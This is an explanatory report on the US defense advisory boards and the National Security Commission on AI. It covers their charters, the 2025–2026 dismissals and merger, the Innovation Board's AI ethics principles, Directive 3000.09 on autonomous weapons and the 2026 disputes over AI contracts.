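# The Defense Policy Board, Defense Innovation Board and Defense Science Board on Artificial Intelligence

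## What is each board asked to do, and which of them still exist?

The Defense Policy Board, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board are groups of outside experts that have advised the US Secretary of Defense on many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). Only the Policy Board still exists under its own name. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, merged the other two into a new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB).

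The Science Board, founded in 1956, advised on science, engineering and acquisition (how DoD develops and buys equipment). Its best-known work on AI is a 2016 study of autonomy, meaning the delegation of decisions to a system that may act within set limits. DoD founded the Innovation Board in 2016 to learn from commercial technology companies, and that board proposed the AI ethics principles that DoD reworded and adopted in 2020. The Policy Board, founded in 1985, advises on strategy, and its record on AI is much harder to find. Congress separately created the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that finished its work in 2021.

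### How a federal advisory committee works

All of these boards are federal advisory committees, which operate under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). They include people from outside government and cannot make decisions. Each board's charter sets its duties, size, budget and reporting line, and lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. DoD set up the Science and Innovation Boards at its own discretion, so it could merge them without asking Congress.

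Work usually starts with a question from a senior official. The *DSB Charter*, filed in May 2022, had the Defense Science Board take up "specific tasks" from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who runs DoD's research. If a task needed a smaller group, an official set one up with written terms of reference, which state the question and limit its scope. The group could not report directly to DoD, so it took its findings to the full board, which debated them and settled on the advice. The charter let the under secretary decide whether to act on that advice.

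Members receive travel costs but no pay. Those who do not already work for the government become special government employees, a part-time status subject to federal ethics rules. Science Board appointees had to complete any financial disclosure those rules required. Members give their own best judgment and do not represent an employer. The charter ruled out any assignment that would involve a member in a particular procurement. A federal official attends every meeting, approves the agenda and can end the session.

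Meetings are open to the public unless an exemption applies, usually the one for classified material. The Innovation Board held some of its sessions in public. In March 2024, its members heard from the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum, a nonprofit, about the obstacles to getting new technology into use, according to a transcript (Defense Innovation Board, 2024). DoD must normally publish a notice fifteen days ahead even for a closed meeting, but it can waive the deadline and has repeatedly done so for the Policy Board. For example, it published the notice for the board's October 9, 2018 meeting on October 10.

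### The charters compared

The Innovation Board has two rows in the table below because its terms changed between the Department of Defense's 2016 *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* and 2020 *Charter Defense Innovation Board*. The STIB's terms come from the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board*. The Policy Board's size and cost come from the charter DoD filed for it in September 2023.

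| Board and charter date | Duties | Reporting line | Maximum members | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Board, September 2023 | Strategic planning; what force structure and modernization mean for strategy; regional defense policy | Secretary and deputy secretary, with the Under Secretary for Policy as sponsor | 25 | $88,400, plus half a staff post |
| Science Board, May 6, 2022 (since merged) | Science, technology, manufacturing, acquisition process | Secretary or deputy secretary, through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 40 | About $3.7 million, plus 4 staff posts |
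| Innovation Board, April 15, 2016 | Organization and process, business concepts, uses of technology | Secretary and deputy secretary, directly | 15 | About $600,000, plus 1 staff post |
| Innovation Board, April 15, 2020 (since merged) | Faster adoption of innovation in DoD's culture, technologies, organization and processes | Secretary and deputy secretary, through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 20 | About $1.75 million, plus 7 staff posts |
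| STIB, February 25, 2026 (current) | Science, technology, innovation, manufacturing, acquisition processes | Secretary or deputy secretary, through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 40 | $7,077,675, including pay for 3 staff posts |

The STIB's cost includes $514,675 of staff pay, which the older charters left out of their dollar figures. Without that pay, the STIB costs $6,563,000 a year, still more than the combined $5.45 million estimated for the Science Board in 2022 and the Innovation Board in 2020. Some of the gap is inflation because the estimates are years apart, but on paper the merger did not make advice cheaper. It did reduce the number of people involved, from a ceiling of 60 members and 11 staff posts to 40 members and 3 posts.

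The Policy Board's budget is much smaller, probably because its members mostly listen to briefings and deliberate for a day or two, without contractors to support long studies. The limit on its membership is a little uncertain. The charter allows 25 members, but the Department of Defense (2023) gave a limit of 20 in a renewal notice published only days earlier and repeated it at the next renewal (Department of Defense, 2025).

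The Innovation Board's reporting line changed after 2016. The board began with direct access to the secretary and deputy secretary, but by 2020 its advice went through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also sponsored the Science Board. The two boards' duties had also become more alike. DoD put nearly the same sentence in the Innovation Board's 2020 charter and the Science Board's 2022 charter, directing each board to the "pressing and complex technological problems facing the DoD" and listing the same areas, from research and engineering to manufacturing.

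The Science Board, Innovation Board and STIB charters in the table do not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and neither does the 2025 notice renewing the Policy Board. The boards take up AI when an official asks about it, and the answer depends a good deal on which board is asked.

A hypothetical study of drone swarms shows how the boards' tasks differ. The Policy Board would consider how swarms affect deterrence, including whether a rival with thousands of cheap drones becomes more willing to start a war, and how the United States should respond. The Science Board would consider whether anyone can test and trust the swarm. Engineers can't try every situation on a range, and they would need to know what the drones do when jamming cuts their links to the operator and to each other. The Innovation Board would look at how DoD buys and updates the software, for instance whether a unit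 that finds a fault gets a fix within a week or waits for the next contract. Today the testing and software problems would both go to the STIB.

The Policy Board part of that illustration is based on a real task. According to the Department of Defense's *Closed Meeting Report of the Defense Policy Board* (2022), the deputy secretary asked the board in September 2022 about fractional orbital bombardment systems, which send a weapon part of the way around the Earth in orbit before it comes down. The board was asked how Chinese and Russian versions affect deterrence and strategic stability and how the United States could respond, not whether the weapons would work technically.

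### The Policy Board's record on AI

The Policy Board meets in closed session to hear classified briefings, so the public record of its work is mainly agendas in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and a few short sets of minutes. The Department of War's *Defense Policy Board Meeting Minutes Archive* holds minutes for only seven meetings, from September 2022 to March 2024. These documents give the subject of a meeting and usually list who briefed the members, but they don't include the board's advice.

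Agendas or minutes are available for sixteen meetings between January 2018 and January 2025, and none mentions AI. Most of the meetings concerned rivals and wars. The board discussed the alignment of Russia and China (Department of Defense notice, March 2020), the war in Ukraine (notice, June 2022), Chinese coercion across the Taiwan Strait (minutes, June 2023), and China's challenge to US forces and industry (notice, September 2023).

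The agenda in the January 2018 notice covered nuclear and missile defense reviews, and the one in May 2018 covered space. The December 2023 notice was about US policy toward Russia through 2050, and the March 2024 notice was about a Chinese attack on the infrastructure DoD depends on. The June 2024 notice was about whether DoD could carry out a full mobilization for a long, intense war.

The trade press covered three more meetings, none of which had AI as a headline subject. *Defense Policy Board to be briefed on Africa* (Liang, 2019) and *Defense Policy Board to discuss China strategy, space deterrence* (Liang, 2020) covered two of them, and Inside Defense reported a December 2021 meeting on the National Defense Strategy.

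The phrase "emerging technology" appears for only one meeting, in December 2022, when the board spent two days on information operations, meaning efforts to influence what adversaries and foreign publics believe. The Department of Defense's *Defense Policy Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) listed "the application of emerging technology" on the agenda alongside social media, and the minutes confirm the item. AI may well have come up, but neither document shows whether it did. The board returned to information operations in March 2023, but the minutes of that meeting don't mention technology. Two other agendas included related topics. The October 2018 notice covered innovation, the industrial base and technology transfer, and the January 2025 notice, on the future security environment, listed "technological change" as part of one intelligence briefing.

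The Defense Policy Board has devoted a whole meeting to one commercial technology, 5G (the fifth generation of mobile networks), in a format that would also have suited AI. The agenda in the Department of Defense's *Defense Policy Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) included intelligence and military officials, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, and a panel from Qualcomm, AT&T and Verizon. Three months later, according to the June 2019 notice, members were due to deliberate on their 5G recommendations and present them to the acting secretary of defense.

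Other DoD boards have named the subject in notices of closed sessions, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why AI is missing from the Policy Board's notices. Liang (2019), in *DSB to discuss counter autonomy, AFSPC, multidomain effects, insider threat*, reported that the Science Board would vote in a closed session on a study of "Counter Autonomy". Inside Defense's *DBB to meet on global security issues and administration transition* reports that the Defense Business Board, which advises on management, named AI in its agenda for a closed session. If DoD had held a Policy Board meeting mainly about AI, the notice would probably have mentioned it.

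That inference is fairly narrow. A briefing on China's armed forces can include a good deal about AI without AI appearing on the agenda, and the board may have given advice without a public report. DoD has called these meetings quarterly, which would mean about 28 from 2018 through 2024, so the record may be missing a third of them. The count also leaves out 2016 and 2017, although the board was active then. The Department of Defense's *Defense Policy Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) announced a closed meeting for May 9, 2016.

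### The dismissals of 2025 and the merger of 2026

On April 23, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of all of DoD's advisory committees. He wrote in a memo that he wanted to "support the new strategic direction and policy priorities of the Department" and bring in new thinking (Bertuca 2025, *Defense Policy Board renewed*). The dismissals followed a 45-day review, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. The Pentagon had also removed many of the Policy Board's influential members in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, and within a month named eight new ones, including former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to a news story reposted on the site of WWSG, a speakers' agency. The 2025 dismissals removed every member, and the Policy Board's seats then stayed empty for fourteen months, even though DoD renewed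 the board in August 2025.

The Science and Innovation Boards never got new members of their own. Hegseth approved their merger on January 29, 2026. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War blamed an "alphabet‑soup era of indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results. It later described the aim as "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations (Department of War, 2026).

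The complaint about overlap has some merit, because the two charters contain matching passages. The complaint about competing recommendations is weaker. A secretary who gets different answers from two boards at least learns that the experts disagree, while a single board could leave that disagreement out of its report. DoD's announcements give no example of a decision that the old arrangement delayed.

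The STIB has two permanent subcommittees, each with up to 15 members unless DoD authorizes more. The Subcommittee on Strategic Options looks for concepts and courses of action in science and technology that would preserve American military dominance. The Subcommittee on National Security Innovation takes over many of the old Innovation Board's subjects, including commercial practice, organizational behavior and ways to move new technology into wide use. *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Milan "Mitch" Nikolich of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory became the first chair in February, and that the board had 33 members by late May.

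The STIB's first job had little to do with AI. Congress wanted to know whether the missile test site and Army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join DoD's group of major test ranges. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) lists three closed days on that question in May 2026. DoD said the meetings had to be closed because classified and unclassified material were too intertwined to discuss separately. PolicyRisk's *DoD Hides Missile Site Secrets in Classified Summit* lists another three closed days on test sites in mid-July. Edwards also mentions an early task on faster software delivery, which is closer to AI because DoD has to update AI systems as it does other software. These sources don't show whether the STIB or the Policy Board has taken up AI since July 2026.

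The Department of War named fifteen new members to the Policy Board. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026) gives the date as June 29, 2026. Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in Trump's first term, is chair, and the former senator Norm Coleman is vice chair. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, drew the most attention. The announcement restated the board's remit but did not explain why each member was chosen, so the official case for them is still mainly the 2025 memo's call for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes".

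Critics object to the members' financial interests. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* counts at least eight of the fifteen members with close ties to the defense industry and foreign governments. Andreessen's firm backs Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI, military technology companies with Pentagon contracts, and NOTUS reports that it has also invested in OpenAI and SpaceX. Theo Wold is senior counselor at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to DoD. Coleman lobbies for the government of Saudi Arabia, and Raed Jarrar of the advocacy group Democracy for the Arab World Now told the magazine that such lobbyists do not belong on the board. Responsible Statecraft also objects to Andreessen's views on AI, citing an essay in which he argued against regulation and for embracing the technology as hard as possible to beat China.

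The magazine's headline goes further than its evidence, because having ties to the defense industry is not the same as working for it. Mike Garcia, one of the members the article discusses, is a former Raytheon executive. The problem is also old, as the magazine acknowledges. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over two years. That count and the newer one of eight in 15 use different tests, so the larger share now doesn't show that conflicts have grown worse. Christopher A. Williams served on the 2003 board and sits on the new one.

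Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid, because DoD wants advice from people who know the technology business, and many of them have money in it. DoD addresses this with a rule in the 2025 renewal notice that members must give advice "free from conflict of interest". The rule is easiest to apply when a particular contract is at stake. But advice to buy more autonomous weapons, or to regulate military AI less, could benefit much of Andreessen's portfolio even if it names no company. If the meeting is closed, the public cannot see whether a member with such an interest sits out the discussion.

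## What did the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles say, and what became of them?

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed that DoD's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD adopted a reworded version of these five principles on February 24, 2020, and wrote them into its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. It does not appear to have withdrawn them. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left them out of the AI strategy he signed in January 2026, and some of his orders are in tension with them.

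### Why DoD asked for principles

In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, a DoD program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google announced in June it would not renew the contract. DoD had reason to worry that engineers elsewhere would refuse military work too. That summer the Innovation Board, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, began a study of AI ethics at DoD's request.

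The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* doesn't mention the protest. The board's members pointed to Chinese and Russian investment in AI, the brittleness of current systems, and the advantage of discussing norms "long before there has been an incident". DoD had also promised guiding principles in its 2018 AI strategy.

The study took 15 months. The board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables attended by AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Members then tested the principles in a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, which looked for weaknesses using intelligence about how AI might appear in war. This process was far more open than the Policy Board's closed meetings, though the classified session's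 findings aren't public.

### The principles applied to one system

Suppose DoD trains an image classifier to find military vehicles in drone video. Under the responsible principle, people have to decide where it is suitable and answer for the results, including a strike on the wrong truck. The equitable principle addresses unintended bias. A classifier trained mostly on European roads might mistake another region's pickup trucks for military vehicles, which would endanger the people riding in them.

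To keep the classifier traceable, engineers would record the training images, labels and every version, so that an investigator could work out why it flagged a school bus. To meet the reliable principle, they would state where it is meant to be used, such as with one type of camera over desert in daylight, and test it in those conditions throughout its life. Good results over desert would not justify using it over snow. A governable classifier would detect signs of trouble, such as a sudden tenfold jump in the number of tanks it identifies, and could be shut off.

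The Defense Innovation Board insisted on distinguishing AI from autonomy. A system that uses AI has very little autonomy if an analyst checks every result, and some autonomous systems contain no AI. That approach let the board cover office software as well as weapons. But it left the most disputed question, when a machine may select and attack a target, to a separate policy, DoD Directive 3000.09.

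### What DoD changed in 2020

*A Closer Look*, published by DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), contains the principles as DoD adopted them. Among other changes, DoD replaced "should" with "will" throughout, which sounds firmer, but neither version includes a penalty for violating them.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 | Effect on the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
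| Responsible | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" | May leave out contractors |
| Responsible | "judgment" | "judgment and care" | Adds a duty of care |
| Responsible | "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "development, deployment, and use" | Drops explicit responsibility for results |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" | "minimize unintended bias" | Accepts that some bias will remain |
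| Equitable | Bias that would "cause harm to persons" | Any unintended bias | Covers more kinds of bias |
| Equitable | "combat or non-combat AI systems" | "AI capabilities" | Little, since DoD applied all five principles to both |
| Traceable | An "engineering discipline" advanced enough for experts to understand DoD's systems | Capabilities "developed and deployed" so that people understand them | Moves the duty from the field as a whole to each system |
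| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | Can include operators, but DoD decides who is relevant |
| Reliable | "domain of use" | "uses" | Less explicit about operating conditions |
| Reliable | "robustness" | "effectiveness" | Less emphasis on coping with unexpected conditions |
| Reliable | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" | Slightly looser about the result of testing |
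| Governable | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | Broader |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | No longer specifies who or what stops the system |
| Governable | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | Same coverage, without the warning about escalation |

DoD weakened the principle in one way by changing it from avoiding bias to minimizing it. Because "minimize" sets no threshold, a team can say it reduced a classifier's errors as far as time allowed and then field it. But the board had asked only for "deliberate steps" to avoid bias, not for a system free of it. DoD also broadened the principle by removing the condition that the bias must harm people. It now covers a supply tool that keeps undersupplying one base for no good reason, even if nobody gets hurt.

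The board's wording on deactivation did not guarantee a human off switch either, because "human or automated" allows one without the other, but it did name both options. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, only an automatic cutoff will work. Engineers following DoD's text could overlook the need for one.

Unintended escalation still falls under "unintended behavior", but testers no longer have a specific reminder to look for it. Both versions also leave out escalation caused by a system working as intended, such as a drone that returns fire as designed and turns a skirmish into a war.

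Dropping "outcomes" and "robustness" may matter more than either of these edits. Keeping "outcomes" would have made it harder for everyone involved in a bad strike to say that they followed the procedure.

### The twelve recommendations and the Joint AI Center

The board added twelve recommendations to help DoD put the principles into practice. Four deal with governance: making the principles official, setting up a senior steering committee, sorting DoD's uses of AI by risk, and checking that the principles are working. Two would expand workforce training and strengthen AI engineering as a discipline, and two would create reliability benchmarks and improve test procedures. The remaining four call for research on deterrence and escalation, research on making AI results reproducible, a university program on AI safety, and an annual conference.

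The board wanted JAIC, which DoD had created in 2018 to speed up its use of AI, to do much of the governance work. JAIC would advise the secretary on making the principles official, build the risk categories and assess how well DoD was applying the principles. DoD followed at least part of this plan. JAIC described itself as the focal point for implementation and said it was running working groups that took advice from the military services and from AI and technology experts across DoD. The arrangement had an obvious weakness, since the office promoting AI was also supposed to check how DoD used it. In 2022 DoD folded JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

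The clearest follow-up was in governance. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in May 2021, and DoD published an implementation plan in 2022 that assigned tasks to its offices. In 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a toolkit to help project teams find and track risks. The toolkit partly provides the risk method the board wanted, though its use is voluntary. On training, DoD issued an AI education strategy in 2020. These steps show that officials assigned work, but they are weaker evidence that programs changed.

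Testing seems to have lagged. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI. Trump also ordered a training curriculum, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and more research on reliability. The order also covers the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't prove that DoD had neglected the board's advice, but it suggests that DoD still lacked standard test methods that satisfied everyone.

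### The principles in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets DoD's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. DoD first issued it in 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that edition on January 25, 2023. The new edition is 24 pages, up from 15, Breaking Defense reported. It adds a flowchart of approval decisions, a working group to oversee the process, and the five AI ethical principles, which new weapons programs must follow. Experts told the outlet that the new edition helped developers navigate the approval process and imposed no major new limits.

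The vehicle classifier would come under the directive if it guided a missile, but probably not if it only sorted video for analysts. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for changing that boundary so that software that combines sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. The speed of recent operations gives the proposal some force. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At that pace, a person who approves each target may not be adding much judgment.

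### Binding force, human judgment and red lines

The principles were largely nonbinding in 2020. The 2023 directive made them a requirement for weapons with autonomous functions, but the secretary can rewrite a directive, and outsiders can't easily check whether programs comply. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes DoD as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. The principles may have stopped or changed a weapon, but the public is unlikely to hear about it.

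Congress gets somewhat more information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons, and to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons DoD has approved and deployed.

Another complaint is that "appropriate levels" of judgment could mean almost anything, so nobody can say what would violate the standard. The phrase appears in the responsible principle and, as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the directive. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then select and attack targets without further human involvement. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a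 ship under missile attack has less time to decide than a crew planning a strike.

Even DoD officials describe the rule inconsistently. One told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In the usual terminology, a human "in the loop" selects the targets. The directive doesn't require that, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that works without a human selecting the targets.

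The principles also contain no red lines, meaning uses that DoD rules out whatever the benefit. The board left them out deliberately, writing that it designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". It argued that the principles rest on existing law, above all the law of war, which already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons and requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The board also cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, with more than 6,900 reactor-years of safe operation, as proof that DoD can manage dangerous technology.

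The legal argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks no law governs military AI, but it is a weaker defense of the principles' vagueness. The law judges commanders on whether they acted in good faith on the information available to them, so a commander who trusts a badly tested classifier may have done nothing illegal. The reliable and traceable principles are meant to prevent that situation, and they need to be specific to do it. The board also conceded in a footnote that the law of war doesn't cover every situation in which DoD might use AI. Domestic surveillance is an obvious example. As for the reactors, the Navy has had decades to refine a few designs, while DoD now wants new AI models within weeks.

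### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Hegseth. It neither mentions the five principles nor withdraws them, but it redefines "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth told DoD to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The CDAO, which had inherited JAIC's work on the principles, had to bring all AI guidance into line with the memo.

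Other parts of the strategy are hard to reconcile with the principle that AI be reliable. Hegseth wants DoD to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. That may be long enough to test a chatbot that drafts memos, but it is very short for a model that helps choose targets. He listed testing and certification among the areas where DoD must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The principles are not in statute, so the board could presumably waive them. Hegseth acknowledged the tradeoff, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

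### How the contract terms fared

Anthropic refused the new terms. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a DoD contract worth up to $200 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policy for DoD, except to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. DoD is not publicly known to use frontier models in fully autonomous weapons, so the argument was mainly about who decides when a model is ready. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

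Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which has a different legal basis. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called that ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

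Other suppliers were more accommodating. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* reports that OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's designation. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" while claiming that its contract contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. Both can be true if the limits only restate current law and policy, but then they could disappear when either changes. Claw Times, a minor site drawing on *The Guardian*, describes agreements with seven companies on such terms.

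By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's civilian purchasing agency, dropped similar language from a draft contract clause in June, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Where the principles stand in late 2026

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, keeps some of the board's ideas under other names. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which brings back the robustness that DoD had cut in 2020. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it, much like the governable principle. But the memorandum addresses only ideological bias, so it would not cover a classifier that misidentifies trucks from one region. It also has no close equivalent of the traceable principle.

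The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged DoD to tighten the directive's definitions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

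DoD does not appear to have announced a new edition by early December. Unless it has issued one unannounced, the 2023 text still applies, and AI in autonomous weapons must follow the five principles.

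## How did the National Security Commission on AI differ from the boards?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) reported to the president and Congress, while the boards report to the Secretary of Defense. It had one subject, a fixed end date and a remit that went well beyond DoD. Its members also gave Congress draft legislation, which made it easier to turn their advice into law. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

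### Who chose the members and set the question

Congress created the commission in August 2018 through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual acts that set defense policy. The chair and the senior minority member of six congressional committees each picked one commissioner, for a total of twelve. The Secretary of Defense picked two more and the Secretary of Commerce one. The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the commission belonged to the executive branch but not to DoD. Congress nevertheless funded it with $10 million from DoD's appropriation.

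Commissioners served for the life of the commission, which Congress first set to end in October 2020 and then extended by a year. Like the boards' members, they could only advise. But the defense secretary chose just two of the fifteen commissioners and had no obvious way to dismiss them all if he disliked their advice. Pete Hegseth dismissed all the boards' members in 2025.

Congress also wrote the commission's question into law, whereas a board would have received its question from an official. The law listed nine subjects, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use and ethics. The commission's main task was to find the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security. In wording the task this way, Congress assumed that the country needed more AI, and the commissioners never seriously questioned that assumption.

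Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members held senior jobs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The rest came mainly from research institutes, universities and government. According to Inside Defense, Senator Mark Warner nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, then withdrew the name and appointed Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund.

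### The final report's argument and its price

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They expected China to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if nothing changed. They also expected military rivals, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and cheap armed drones, and thought people could not defend against these without AI of their own.

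Half of NSCAI's *Final Report* is about defense and intelligence. The other half covers matters that no DoD board could have done much about, including immigration, schools, patents and diplomacy. The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president. They called the shortage of skilled people the government's biggest obstacle, and proposed a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants and a reserve corps of part-time experts. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

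Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip manufacturing would cost "perhaps $35 billion". They asked for another $40 billion to expand federal AI research, called that a "modest down payment", and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. Under their plans, DoD's AI research budget would rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Non-defense research funding would double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

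Non-defense spending fell far short of the commission's target. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts it at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's schedule required for that year. Private investment in AI had passed $109 billion in 2024, which weakens the case that the country could not compete without the federal money, but companies don't necessarily pay for the same research. Congress did more on chips, putting tens of billions of dollars into domestic manufacturing through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, though the commission was only one of many groups asking for it.

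The commissioners also wanted DoD and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For DoD, that meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software, and faster purchasing. The commissioners left DoD to set its own performance goals, so outsiders have no agreed test of whether it met the deadline.

### Positions on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and testing

In the chapter of its report titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, which was already US policy. The commissioners wanted Russia and China to make the same commitment, though they accepted that nobody could verify it. They argued that each country has less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it believes the others aren't building one. They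 did not object to AI in early warning, for example to combine data from several sensors and filter out false alarms.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They judged that a properly designed and tested weapon could comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorized its use, and that DoD's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this. They saw little evidence that US competitors had equally strict procedures. In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2021), they argued that any promise from Russia or China to honor a ban would probably be empty. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, many human rights and arms control advocates don't trust fully autonomous weapons to follow the law of war at all.

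The commissioners' two positions seem inconsistent. They wanted an unverifiable promise from Russia and China on nuclear weapons, but treated the same countries' promises on autonomous weapons as worthless. The best defense is that a nuclear pledge would only restate current US policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would take away weapons the commissioners thought the United States needed. They did ask DoD and the Department of Energy to research ways of verifying a future agreement, so they had not ruled out arms control for good.

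The commission's advice on testing was less contentious. "Justified confidence", a term it took from an international engineering standard, means having good grounds to trust a system before depending on it. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* treats both too much and too little trust as dangers. An operator who has watched a target-recognition system succeed a hundred times may no longer be checking it when it encounters unfamiliar terrain.

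The commissioners concluded that traditional testing could not give enough assurance about AI and that the government needed an entirely new type of testing. They recommended that DoD test AI continuously instead of once before delivery and build physical and virtual ranges for it, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology supply standards and metrics. They also wanted every national security agency and military service to have a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only DoD had at the time. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quoted the testing advice two years later, but President Trump was still ordering standardized test methods in June 2026.

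### How advice became law

NSCAI made recommendations before its final report. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of legislative language so that members of Congress could put its ideas straight into bills. The final report also included draft laws and executive orders.

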